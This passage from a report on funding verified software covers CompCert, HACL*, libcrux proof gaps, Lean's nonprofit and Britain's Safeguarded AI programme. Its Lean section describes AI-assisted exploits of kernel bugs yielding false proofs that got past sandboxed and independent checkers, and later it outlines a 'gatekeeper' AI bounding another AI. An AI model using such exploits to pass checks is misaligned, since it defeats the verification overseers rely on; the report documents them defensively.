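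The most useful number for this purpose is how long an ordinary engineer takes to repair a proof after a typical change, but none of the PROVERS teams seems to have published it. The research centre may still do so. Teams were working by spring 2024, so a 42-month programme should run into 2027.

If PROVERS succeeds, it will help even projects that DARPA no longer funds, because whoever takes over a verified program will spend less on maintaining it. But its tools will still need maintainers after the programme ends.

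### Paying for adoption

DARPA has started to share the cost of putting its tools into use. Under its Resilient Software Systems Capstone programme, DARPA and the armed services jointly pay for projects of about 24 months on equipment already in service. The first is on the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to the news site MeriTalk. DARPA is also offering seed money to toolmakers who team up with defence contractors.

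The projects will measure how much money, time and expertise formal methods require. HACMS showed that Boeing's engineers could convert a helicopter, but a military buyer also needs to know what the next conversion will cost. The armed services are better placed than DARPA to pay for upkeep, because they operate the same aircraft for decades. However, long-term maintenance of the tools is not among Capstone's stated objectives, which are more secure software, quicker approval, simpler testing and a guide to best practice.

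Maintenance would be cheap compared with the original research. In its peak year, HACMS received about 96 times what the seL4 Foundation expected from membership fees in 2025. One per cent of the programme's total budget would have paid a senior engineer for more than six years, at the rate the foundation used in 2021.

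## CompCert and HACL*: verified code that companies adopted

Few defence companies adopted DARPA's verification tools. The C compiler CompCert and the cryptographic library HACL* have had more success with industry. Inria, France's national institute for computer science, built CompCert and helped build HACL*. Companies must buy a licence to use CompCert commercially, while anyone can use HACL* for free.

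### What CompCert guarantees

A compiler bug can introduce errors into a correct program, and a proof about the source code won't reveal them. Xavier Leroy's team at Inria therefore used Rocq to verify the CompCert compiler. According to CompCert's documentation, the assembly code it generates behaves as the semantics of the source code prescribes. DeepSpec hoped to build on this guarantee.

This applies to every program that CompCert accepts, but C sometimes leaves the compiler a choice. Suppose a program adds f() and g(), where f prints "A" and g prints "B". C doesn't fix the order of the two calls, so the compiled program may print AB or BA, but nothing else.

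The guarantee doesn't apply if the program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. It also covers compilation only as far as assembly code. Users have to supply their own preprocessor, assembler and linker, according to AbsInt's *Factsheet CompCert C Compiler*, and a bug in any of these could still introduce errors into the final program.

Testing supports the proof. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes researchers who spent about six CPU-years trying to break CompCert and found it apparently unbreakable. AbsInt sells the compiler and chose a flattering quotation, but the testers were trying to find bugs.

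### Who pays for CompCert

CompCert officially began in 2005 with money from Inria and France's research funding agency, according to the encyclopedia article *CompCert*. In 2014 Inria agreed to let AbsInt, a German software company, sell commercial licences. Under this form of dual licensing, anyone can download the source code and proofs and use them free for research, teaching, evaluation or personal projects.

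AbsInt provides support and maintenance for CompCert and contributes to its development, while Leroy remains the lead developer. Paying customers can also get an add-on that checks the later stages of compilation, which is available only from AbsInt, according to the company's *Try CompCert now*. CompCert had a new release in February 2026, 21 years after the project began.

CompCert's main market is embedded software whose failure could be dangerous, such as flight control. Engineers in these industries often turn off a compiler's optimisations because unoptimised code is easier to check against the source. AbsInt says that on typical embedded processors CompCert's code runs about twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, the standard free compiler. CompCert's code is about 20% slower than GCC's at a high optimisation level. The Institute of Flight System Dynamics at the Technical University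 of Munich reported that CompCert had shortened the running time of its flight control algorithms enough to make room for more functions.

So these users get faster programs as well as more assurance. A company that already trusts GCC's optimisations would pay for a licence and get slower code, which may be why CompCert hasn't spread to ordinary software.

Charging for commercial use reduces the free-rider problem that limits the seL4 Foundation's income, but it also means that other people can't freely build products on CompCert. Grenoble-INP, the French research agency CNRS and the chipmaker Kalray have extended a version of CompCert, partly by adding support for another processor design, but under the same non-commercial licence. If Inria and AbsInt both lost interest, commercial users would need a new agreement with the copyright holders before they could take over, whereas seL4's users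 didn't need anyone's permission to continue in 2021.

### How HACL* turns proofs into C

HACL* came from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started with Inria in 2016. Carnegie Mellon University also joined. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues recount in *Project Everest* (2026) that Microsoft funded the project through an internal scheme modelled on the National Science Foundation programme that paid for DeepSpec. Twenty-one researchers and engineers at Microsoft and four in France signed up at the start, planning to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions.

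Most of HACL* goes through three steps:

1. A researcher writes the algorithm in Low*, a C-like part of the programming language F*, together with a mathematical specification.
2. F* turns the claim that the code meets the specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver called Z3 tries to prove them. If Z3 fails, the researcher adds intermediate steps.
3. A compiler called KaRaMeL removes the proofs and translates the code into readable C.

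F* also rejects code that branches on a secret or uses one as an array index, because the time such code takes can reveal the secret. For the fastest routines, the team wrote and verified assembly code with another tool, Vale.

HACL*'s roughly 245,000 lines of F* and Vale source, including specifications and proofs, produce about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is 1.8 lines of source per line of output, compared with about 23 lines of proof per line of C in the original seL4 proof. Z3's automation explains some of the difference, but the comparison overstates HACL*'s advantage because its developers often prove a general version of an algorithm once and generate a separate copy for each type of processor. In a related project, 40,000 lines of source could generate more than three million lines of C.

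Relying on Z3 also makes maintenance harder. Renaming a variable can make Z3 fail to find a proof it found before. The Everest team stayed on a 2019 version of Z3 until 2024, partly for this reason. HACL* also fell behind changes to F* in 2017 and 2018, and it took nearly a year to catch up and then keep pace.

### Why Firefox, Linux and Python adopted it

Mozilla was the first major user. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/HACL** records how its cryptographic library, NSS, added algorithms one after another, beginning with the key-exchange method Curve25519. About 17 algorithms in NSS now come from HACL*. Jason Donenfeld added Everest's version of Curve25519 to the WireGuard networking code in the Linux kernel. After a security vulnerability, Python adopted a large part of HACL*, starting with the hash functions.

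These projects could copy the few files they wanted instead of depending on the whole library. The code was also at least as fast as what it replaced. Because KaRaMeL produces readable C, the projects' engineers could review it without learning F*, and could maintain it themselves if the researchers disappeared. Ahman and colleagues consider this reassurance an important reason for the adoption. However, if anyone edits the C directly, the proof no longer applies to it.

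Users also asked for changes. Python needed HACL* to handle running out of memory, which HACL* had not fully modelled originally, so the researchers changed both the code and the proofs. They had also built and verified a layer that picks the fastest version of an algorithm for each processor, but outside users haven't asked for it because most already have their own.

The most ambitious part of Everest didn't last in production. The team wrote a complete implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, but never finished proving the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. Microsoft used the unverified handshake in early versions of a networking library, then switched to Schannel, its existing TLS implementation, once Schannel supported the new version of the protocol.

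### After Everest

By 2021 the Everest team had begun to move on to other topics. HACL* still gets new algorithms and regular maintenance, and Inria runs one of the systems that rebuild it automatically. F*'s developers also test their changes against projects that depend on the language. Project Everest now describes the original repository as HACL*'s "research home" and refers people who want production code to Cryspen's packages.

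Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who worked on HACL* at Inria, co-founded Cryspen, a start-up that works on verified cryptography. In *HACL Packages*, Kiefer (2022) announced that the Tezos blockchain and Nomadic Labs had begun working with Cryspen to make HACL* a viable long-term choice for Tezos, which used it for most of its cryptography. As with seL4 and Proofcraft, a company now employs some of the people who understand the proofs.

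Cryspen also develops libcrux, a newer library written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It combines code from HACL* with new algorithms that Cryspen writes in Rust and verifies with a tool called hax, which translates them into F*. Mozilla already uses some of libcrux's post-quantum cryptography (methods meant to resist quantum computers), although Cryspen still labels the library as pre-release.

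### Bugs in and around the proofs

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that in nine years HACL*'s developers twice found errors in the specifications they were proving code against. Users more often found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of handwritten C that come with the generated code. Ahman and colleagues count 26 bugs in F* that could have let it accept a false proof, and six bugs in KaRaMeL that only testing revealed.

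In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had worked on one of Everest's tools, began publishing bugs in Cryspen's libraries. By June, Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, had counted thirteen, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. These examples show several ways in which a bug can escape a proof:

| Where | What was wrong | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
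| KaRaMeL | (255 + 1) / 2 gave 128 in the generated C, but 0 in the 8-bit arithmetic of the proof | Nobody had verified KaRaMeL's code |
| hpke-rs, an encryption library | After about 4.3 billion messages a counter returned to zero, which could expose messages | The code had no proof |
| Specification of ML-KEM in libcrux | A wrong constant for rounding | The build accepted the relevant proof without checking it |
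| Proof about ML-KEM in libcrux | A lemma stated that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | The build skipped this slow proof by default |

ML-KEM is a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. One step multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program adds half of 2^d before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, about half of 3,329, so with d = 1 it turned zero into 832. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, points out that libcrux's actual code used the right constant.

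This error therefore didn't cause users to receive wrong code, but it does mean that nobody can have proved the code met the specification. For that part of libcrux, users were relying on tests and careful programming. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

Bhargavan replied on 12 February that bugs had appeared in unverified components but that nobody had found any in the verified code. He acknowledged that Cryspen hadn't verified all of libcrux, and said that any change had to pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepted it. Symbolic Software answered the same day with the ML-KEM errors, and reported that no script in the repository switched on the skipped proofs.

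Kobeissi's company sells security audits, and it says Cryspen had already blocked it on GitHub and closed its proposed fixes. Even so, the errors are in public code and the arithmetic is easy to check. Kobeissi seems to be right that Cryspen claimed more in the documentation than it had proved. Bhargavan is also right that unverified code has been the main source of harm. One bug in such code caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

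Cryspen then fixed some of the bugs. An advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of them, and Symbolic Software (2026) records March fixes for two more in a digital signature library. Cryspen also began revising its documentation. According to the flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan told The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories."

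Cryspen could prevent the worst of this confusion by running every proof regularly, even if the slow ones run only overnight, and generating the list of verified modules from the results. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but also found that the two organisations managed them very differently.

### Microsoft verifies its own code

A company can also verify code it already owns. SymCrypt is Microsoft's cryptographic library for products including Windows and Azure. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announced complete proofs for the library's new Rust versions of ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. Test builds of Windows already use this code.

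Microsoft's engineers write ordinary Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean. A Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a Lean function that takes one array and returns another, or reports that the program has crashed. Verification engineers then prove that the Lean function returns what the specification requires. AI agents write much of the proof and repair it when the code changes.

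The specification follows the published standard almost line by line, so that cryptographers can compare the two. Microsoft can also run the specification on official test cases, and a test like this should have caught the rounding error in libcrux's specification. Users still have to trust Aeneas, the Rust compiler and Microsoft's models of special processor instructions.

With HACL*, the people who understood the proofs and the people who shipped the code mostly worked for different organisations. At Microsoft, a dashboard shows the product's developers what has a proof and which assumptions remain. Microsoft's experience with EverParse, an earlier Everest tool, suggests that this arrangement can last. Microsoft added EverParse to the Windows build system to generate code that checks incoming network data. When engineers need a change, they edit a short description of the data format and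 EverParse generates new verified C, which nobody has patched by hand in five years.

In-house verification still depends on outsiders. SymCrypt's proofs need Lean, which is developed by a nonprofit that received a record donation from Amazon in the same month. Aeneas has other users too. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using Aeneas or hax on cryptographic code for an Ethereum project, with AI systems finding the proofs.

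### Is a paying user the best guarantee?

CompCert is the best evidence that paying users keep verified software maintained. It has had commercial support for twelve years, and its customers have a reason to care about the theorem itself. But Inria has also employed its lead developer, so licence fees alone may not have sustained it.

Users of cryptography mostly need code that works. They could notice Signal's decryption failures, but a skipped proof causes no visible problem, and it took a hostile critic to find the skipped proofs in libcrux. Paying users therefore protect a proof best when they need the proof itself, for example to satisfy a regulator or to keep changing the code safely.

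AI makes it less important for a user to pay for the first version. In November 2026, maintainers of widely used cryptographic libraries released Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library that language models wrote in assembly and proved correct in Lean. It covers every algorithm in a popular Python cryptography library, on six types of processor. Language models also drafted the specifications, but people had to review them and will have to keep doing so as algorithms and processors change.

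Much of what provable AI safety needs has no obvious customer. Mozilla can compile HACL*'s C code into Firefox without F*, so it has little direct reason to pay for F*'s upkeep. Companies also have little direct reason to pay for general proof libraries or DeepSpec's connecting proofs, which users never see in a product. An engineering company may pay for a model of its own aircraft or power station, but it has less reason to maintain one that its competitors can use.

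Safety specifications are even harder to fund this way. HACL*, libcrux and SymCrypt all started from public standards that had already been agreed. For AI systems, someone would first have to write such a standard, and the companies best able to pay for that work are the ones the standard would restrict.

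## The Lean FRO: a five-year nonprofit for a proof assistant

Mathlib and Microsoft's proofs for SymCrypt depend on Lean. More than 9,000 projects on GitHub also depended on it by June 2026, according to slides from the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO, 2026). This nonprofit has paid people to develop and maintain Lean since July 2023. An FRO is a team with a fixed lifespan, run like a start-up, that builds one public good for science. The Lean FRO began with a five-year plan, which ends in the summer of 2028.

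### Why Lean got its own nonprofit

Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) argued in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* that some useful tools suit neither universities, which reward individual achievement over teamwork, nor companies, which have little reason to give their work away. Government agencies mostly divide their money among separate laboratories and contractors, as DARPA did in HACMS. A focused research organization (FRO) would instead employ one full-time team, with goals set in advance and enough money to recruit from industry.

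Rodriques and Marblestone also wanted each FRO to have an end date, so that it wouldn't drift from its goal. Funders would renew it only in exceptional cases. As the end approached, the FRO would bring together the people who depended on its results and help its staff move on. A new company, a larger public project or a permanent facility might then take over.

They asked the US government to fund sixteen FROs at $25 million to $75 million each over five to seven years. With backing from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, Marblestone later co-founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that starts FROs, including the Lean FRO.

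The Sloan Foundation, an early donor, gave a grant of $1,967,868 for Lean (*Convergent Research*, 2023). It thought Lean was the clear frontrunner among open source proof assistants but still needed a lot of work on automation, speed and ease of use. It supported this approach because it had found "years ago" that the usual academic structures and incentives didn't suit such tasks.

Error messages are a good example. Lean used to display a message that a problem was "often due to metavariables", which meant nothing to most beginners. Its developers replaced this with a note on which argument types Lean was still missing. Such work helps thousands of people but doesn't earn anyone a doctorate. University groups have kept the Isabelle proof assistant going for decades, so Sloan's judgement may be too strong, although Isabelle's developers were in trouble once two professors retired.

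### Who works there and who pays

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, is the Lean FRO's chief architect, and Sebastian Ullrich is head of engineering. De Moura also works for Amazon Web Services. Many of the staff came from Lean's user community, according to the Lean FRO's website. In the first year, Mac Malone looked after the build tool, Marc Huisinga the editor support, and David Thrane Christiansen the documentation.

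Besides Sloan, the early supporters included the Simons Foundation International, the Richard Merkin Foundation and Alex Gerko. In July 2025 Gerko announced another $10 million, half for the Mathlib Initiative and half for the Lean FRO. The Lean FRO's half pays for a three-year project with one principal engineer and four senior engineers (de Moura 2026, *The State of Lean*).

These figures allow a rough estimate of what such work costs:

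- Five engineers working for three years make 15 person-years.
- $5 million divided by 15 is about $333,000 per person-year.

This is the most each engineer can cost if the gift is to cover all five for the full three years. It must cover salary, taxes, computers and administration. Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at $139,000 per person-year, but most of that work was done before 2010.

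The gift is for new products: a version of Lean that runs in a web browser, tools for writing papers and textbooks, and improvements to the editor. It doesn't cover upkeep of the kernel or the compiler, which the Lean FRO has to pay for with other money.

In February 2026 the AI company Harmonic gave the Lean FRO $300,000, which would pay for about eleven months of one engineer at the rate above. Harmonic says in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* that its main product relies on Lean to check answers. In July, Amazon announced the largest single donation in the Lean FRO's history. It didn't publish the amount, but if the description is correct, the donation was more than Gerko's $5 million. The known gifts therefore total at least $12 million, not counting the Simons and Merkin grants. That is roughly half of the lowest budget that Rodriques and Marblestone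 proposed.

### Three years of promises

The Lean FRO's first roadmap, for August 2023 to July 2024, listed more than twenty pieces of work. The Lean FRO's second and the Lean FRO's third were shorter but still specific enough to compare with the results:

| Work | When promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Verso, a tool for writing documentation | Year 1 | First public version in January 2024 |
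| Module system | Years 1 and 2 | In place by the end of 2025 |
| New code generator | To start in year 2 | In use from June 2025 |
| `grind`, a tactic for automatic proof | Year 2 | Released in August 2025 |
| Release candidate for standard library 1.0 | Year 3 | Basic parts still not stable in August 2026 |
| Compiled programs that use memory more efficiently | Year 3 | Programming to start in 2027 |
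| Code formatter | Years 1 and 3 | Planned again for year 4 |
| Debugger | To start in year 2 or 3 | Dropped in August 2026 |

The module system reduces how much Lean has to recheck when people edit large libraries. Suppose file B uses a theorem from file A. If somebody rewrites the theorem's proof without changing its statement, B isn't affected, so Lean shouldn't have to check it again. The module system records what each file makes available to others, which lets Lean skip these checks. It also cut the memory needed to open all of Mathlib from 6 GB to 3 GB.

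The `grind` tactic collects the facts available in a proof and repeatedly derives new ones from them. For example, from a = b and f(a) = 3, it derives f(b) = 3. Separate parts of the program handle arithmetic and algebra, and share their results. By January 2026 Mathlib used `grind` more than 2,800 times. The Z3 solver, which HACL* relies on, does similar reasoning, but `grind` has to produce a proof that Lean's kernel can check. In one case `grind` treated two forms of the same number as different values, and the kernel rejected the resulting proof.

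The new code generator, the part of the compiler that turns Lean programs into machine instructions, replaced one written in C++. De Moura began work on it in late 2022 but set it aside until 2025. In its second roadmap, the Lean FRO promised the generator only "bandwidth-permitting", so even a funded team had to postpone a central piece of engineering.

People outside the Lean FRO's staff still contributed important work. Six releases together cut the number of instructions needed to build Mathlib by about a fifth, and the largest single improvement, 8.1%, came from an outside contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid.

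In 2023 a Lean proof was often more than 20 times as long as the same proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean FRO wanted to reduce this ratio to 5 or less, but was still working out how to measure it reliably. The later roadmaps don't include the target, and there seems to be no published measurement of the ratio.

The Lean FRO delivered most of the big items within about a year of the date it had first given, which is a good record for software. The formatter, which arranges code in a consistent layout, looks like a smaller job but has been delayed the longest, probably because Lean lets users invent their own notation and a formatter has to handle all of it.

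### Shorter plans and fewer breaking changes

In August 2026 the Lean FRO replaced its yearly roadmaps with six-month ones because its field was "changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead." The first six-month roadmap covers September 2026 to February 2027.

AI is changing the Lean FRO's priorities. Users had often asked for a debugger, but AI agents have become good at finding bugs and suggesting repairs, so the Lean FRO decided that its few compiler engineers should work on other things. It is instead developing a tool that lets AI agents work with Lean. It also wants its automatic tactics to fail quickly and report why, since AI-generated proofs now account for much of their use. In a project called Hex, Lean FRO staff write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write the programs and the proofs.

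People who maintain proofs may care more about de Moura's promise to users in January 2026 that that year would be the last with significant changes to the language and standard library. Until then, upgrades would keep causing work. In August, for instance, Lean became stricter about when it treats two types as the same, which could stop a tactic from applying a theorem it had used before. Users could temporarily restore the old behaviour, but they eventually had to fix the affected code.

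If the Lean FRO keeps this promise, every project that depends on Lean will take less work to maintain. A handover would also be easier, because a smaller team can look after a language that changes slowly.

### The kernel bugs of July and August 2026

Lean's developers have always presented its small kernel as a reason to trust it. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug, one that lets the kernel accept a false statement, in the whole life of Lean 3. Then, within a month in the summer of 2026, the Lean FRO fixed eight bugs that could have made Lean 4 accept a false theorem:

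| Release | Soundness bugs fixed | Who found them |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | One in the kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | One in the kernel | Ramana Kumar, with AI; Kiran Gopinathan reported it |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Three more, one of them in the module system | Not named in the release notes |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Two in the kernel and one in the supporting runtime | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models |

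None of these bugs was likely to affect someone writing honest proofs. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that Hulin's bug helped only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, which already had simpler ways to cheat. Kumar's bug, the one behind the false Collatz disproof, was more serious because it could also get past comparator, the Lean FRO's sandboxed program for judging untrusted proofs. One of the three other bugs described in the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) could get past comparator too, unless the user added an independent checker.

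Lean's developers fixed Kumar's bug in an hour. Joachim Breitner then reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and The Lean Language Reference dates the corrected release to the same day. That speed may not be typical, since the release notes don't give report dates for the other bugs. But a patch release fixed Selsam's three bugs only eleven days after the previous version.

AI helped find and exploit these bugs. Kumar's proof also exploited a bug in the independent checker nanoda, which someone had reported only about a week before the Lean bug. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced then because models had become strong enough to find them. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that an AI agent at OpenAI turned one of Selsam's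 bugs into two different false proofs. Trail of Bits also used GPT-5.6 to find its string-slicing bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

These bugs also weaken de Moura's argument from January that several independent kernels are very unlikely to all accept a bad proof. For example, if two checkers each had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a bad proof, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept it one time in a million. But an attacker can choose which proofs to submit, and an AI agent can keep searching until it finds a bad one that both checkers accept.

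The checkers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. Part of Carneiro's checker was a translation of the official kernel, so it had the same bug that Kumar exploited. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on one of Selsam's bugs, although Carneiro's checker probably would have rejected it. A third checker is therefore worth adding, especially if its developers start from Lean's rules rather than existing code.

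### What the Lean FRO did next

Version 4.33.0 included twelve changes to make the kernel safer, most of which went beyond fixing known soundness bugs. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes more such changes. For example, the kernel now checks some of the rules it generates, which it previously trusted.

The Lean FRO also plans to make rechecking proofs a routine part of using Lean. A new command, `lake check`, will export a project's proofs and recheck them with the official kernel. Users will be able to choose a different checker or run all the checkers that come with Lean. They will also be able to build a project without kernel checks and do all the checking separately, which should make it clearer what a successful build guarantees.

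The Lean FRO was less prepared to handle security reports. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, noted that Lean had no written security policy and no private way to report a vulnerability on GitHub. Gopinathan's report was therefore public from the start, though Kumar's false proof had already been online for three days. Brossard also wrote on 2 August that no stable release had the fix, but Lean's release notes list one with the fix, dated 28 July. An official security notice could have prevented this confusion. Brossard warned that anyone who had used Lean proofs to certify a product would have to recheck them with a corrected kernel.

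*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in the proof assistant Isabelle too, and that another could turn up at any time.

Volunteers might also have fixed Kumar's bug in an hour. Nanoda is an outside project, and its bug was already fixed when Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Paid staff probably mattered more in the following weeks, when several people had to put other work aside to search the kernel for related problems. AI models will probably find more bugs as they improve, so someone will still have to be available to do this work after 2028.

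### What a foundation pays for

Sloan's grant record describes a plan to turn the Lean FRO into a permanent Lean Foundation. In its first two roadmaps, the Lean FRO also hoped to become a foundation like those behind Rust and Linux. Rust has far more users than Lean, and many large companies depend on it, but its recent history shows that a foundation doesn't guarantee that anyone pays the maintainers.

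The Rust Foundation announced a separate Maintainers Fund in 2025, when many maintainers were unsure how they could continue. It wanted to provide more lasting support than its earlier grants and fellowships had. By June 2026 the problem was worse. *Launching the Rust Foundation Maintainers Fund* (Rust Blog, 2026) reported that important maintainers were losing their funding because companies had changed their budgets.

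*Funding team progress update* (Matsakis, 2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of active Rust maintainers. Only 35% received any money for their work on Rust, even counting small monthly donations. Contributors still spent an average of about 40 hours a month on it. When the funding team asked who wanted support, 45 people applied.

The fund had $350,000. Rust Foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence* lists Google, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Rust's Leadership Council as the donors. The funding team set a flat rate of $10,000 a month for full-time work and chose one full-time and three half-time maintainers for the first year. The full-time maintainer cost $120,000 and the three half-time maintainers together cost $180,000, which left $50,000 for two smaller grants and anything else. Rust Foundation's *Maintainers Fund* has since added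 a maintainer for Cargo, Rust's build tool.

These are one-year contracts, which the fund expects but doesn't promise to renew. The team considered offering permanent jobs but didn't have the steady income. One of its principles is to "fund what no one else will", meaning reviews, repairs and sorting through bug reports, which companies rarely sponsor.

Employing even five maintainers would cost a Lean foundation $600,000 a year at Rust's rate, or about $1.7 million at the upper limit implied by Gerko's gift. If it relied on donations or fees, it would have to raise roughly two to five times as much as Rust's fund did, every year. By comparison, the seL4 Foundation expected about $250,000 in membership fees in 2025.

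### Amazon and the end of the five years

Nobody seems to have announced a successor to the Lean FRO. The Lean FRO still lists long-term self-sustainability as a goal, but its third and fourth roadmaps don't mention a foundation. Gerko's three-year gift should run out around the summer of 2028. XTX Markets, Gerko's company, has announced another $13.5 million for mathematics research with Renaissance Philanthropy, but there seems to be no public record of a second gift to the Lean FRO.

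Amazon's donation makes a sudden closure less likely. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* describes the donation as substantial and long-term. One Amazon product keeps AI agents within set limits, and Amazon uses Lean to prove that the language for writing those limits works correctly. It also uses Lean to verify privacy software and the compiler for its AI chips. Amazon therefore needs the proofs themselves, as CompCert's customers do.

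But the Lean FRO now depends on Amazon for both its largest donation and its chief architect's job. If Amazon changed its priorities, as Data61 did with the seL4 team, Lean could lose both at once. Amazon also donates to Rust's fund and has pushed for an Isabelle foundation, so one budget cut could hurt several projects.

Amazon could also influence what the Lean FRO works on without asking for anything improper. The Lean FRO already explains its tools for AI agents by citing what "customers" say they want. There is no sign that mathematicians have lost out so far, since the current plan includes further work on making Mathlib faster. Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services, says customers, auditors and regulators will trust proofs more if they can inspect the tools themselves, which is also a reason to keep Lean independent.

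The best protection would be several large donors, and there are many candidates. Google and Microsoft use Lean, and a group of AI start-ups depends on it. One of them, Pramaana Labs, raised $27 million in June 2026 for verification based on Lean. Yet Harmonic is the only start-up whose gift appears in the Lean FRO's published history, and the others can wait for Amazon to pay for Lean's development.

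If the money did run out, users could keep checking their proofs with the current version of Lean, because the code is open source and several groups have written their own kernels. The official kernel has only about 8,000 lines, but other parts would be harder to take over. In 2023 the Lean FRO considered the module system unsuitable for new contributors. It considered speeding up the elaborator, which translates what people write into terms the kernel checks, unsuitable for any outside contributors. Few people outside its staff are therefore likely to know these parts well, so a successor would need to hire some of the same engineers before they found other jobs.

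## Safeguarded AI: a government programme aimed at AI safety

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British government programme, was aimed at AI safety from the start, whereas Lean's developers set out to build a better proof assistant, for which AI safety is only one possible use. David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme to try that kind of approach on real problems. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Partway through, its managers cancelled the team that was going to do the machine learning and moved the applications from power grids and supply chains to cybersecurity.

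### ARIA and the gatekeeper plan

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which an Act of Parliament created to fund research that probably wouldn't happen otherwise. Like DARPA, ARIA gives each programme's director a lot of power over which teams to fund, and The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) calls ARIA the ‘British DARPA’. ARIA's chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, the first manager of DARPA's HACMS programme.

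Dalrymple's original thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that makes sure another AI system acts only within agreed limits. For an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. AI systems help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it.
2. Other AI systems train a neural network to run the grid, in a form that is easy to verify.
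3. An AI system searches for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a stated bound, and a verified checker checks the proof.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection:

| Area | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians model their own field |
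| Machine learning | A provably safe system couldn't compete | A simulated controller with proven bounds that outperforms uncertified ones |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that runs such a system in production |

The programme also had a political argument, based on game theory. It assumed that countries could agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until it was safe to do more. Whether they would want to depended on how long they would have to wait and how much of AI's economic value they could have in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated that people expected a wait of 30 years with 3% of the value, in which case nobody would want an agreement. A successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. Cooperating would then be rational for each country as long as the others did too. The numbers were guesses, and even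 in the hopeful case governments would have to give up most of AI's value for more than a decade.

### One language for many kinds of model

Engineers describe a power grid's physics with differential equations, but they might use Markov processes for random failures and Petri nets for a supply chain. These different kinds of model become a problem when one system affects another. For example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so a proof about the grid during an epidemic needs a model that combines both.

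ARIA's theory teams are therefore working on a general language for defining and combining these more specialised ones. They base it on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relationships between them. Circuits, Petri nets and the structure of computer programs can all be drawn as diagrams of connected parts, and category theory provides rules for joining these diagrams. Ideally, someone could prove a property of each part separately and then derive a property of the whole.

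The language must allow state spaces that are infinite, or even infinite-dimensional, with the only restriction that they be σ-compact, meaning that each is a countable union of compact sets. The real number line qualifies because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover it. The language must also allow two kinds of uncertainty. A modeller may know that a pump fails 2% of the time, or only that the figure is between 1% and 3%, with no basis for calling any value in that range more likely than another.

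Proofs about such systems often rely on certificates. One kind, a supermartingale, gives every state of the system a number V that meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

If the system starts in a state where V is 0.01, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. If each run were stopped as soon as it became unsafe, and more than 1% of runs ended that way, the average of V would eventually exceed 0.01. The third condition rules this out because it keeps the average from rising. An AI system can train a neural network to find a suitable V, and a small program can then check the conditions. Ammann expects the checking to take far less computation than the search.

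ARIA funded 22 theory projects, including those led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford, Radu Calinescu at York, Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham and David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK. In August 2026, fifteen were still active and seven had closed, possibly just because they had finished. Myers and Matteo Capucci, who leads another of the projects, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability certificates for separate parts of a system.

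The teams' main output is supposed to be a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. ARIA doesn't seem to have published it yet. To produce it, 22 groups have to agree on one set of definitions. Mathlib's maintainers deal with the same problem every day, but they have the authority to reject contributions that don't fit, and it isn't clear who has that authority in ARIA's programme.

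### A database that checks proofs

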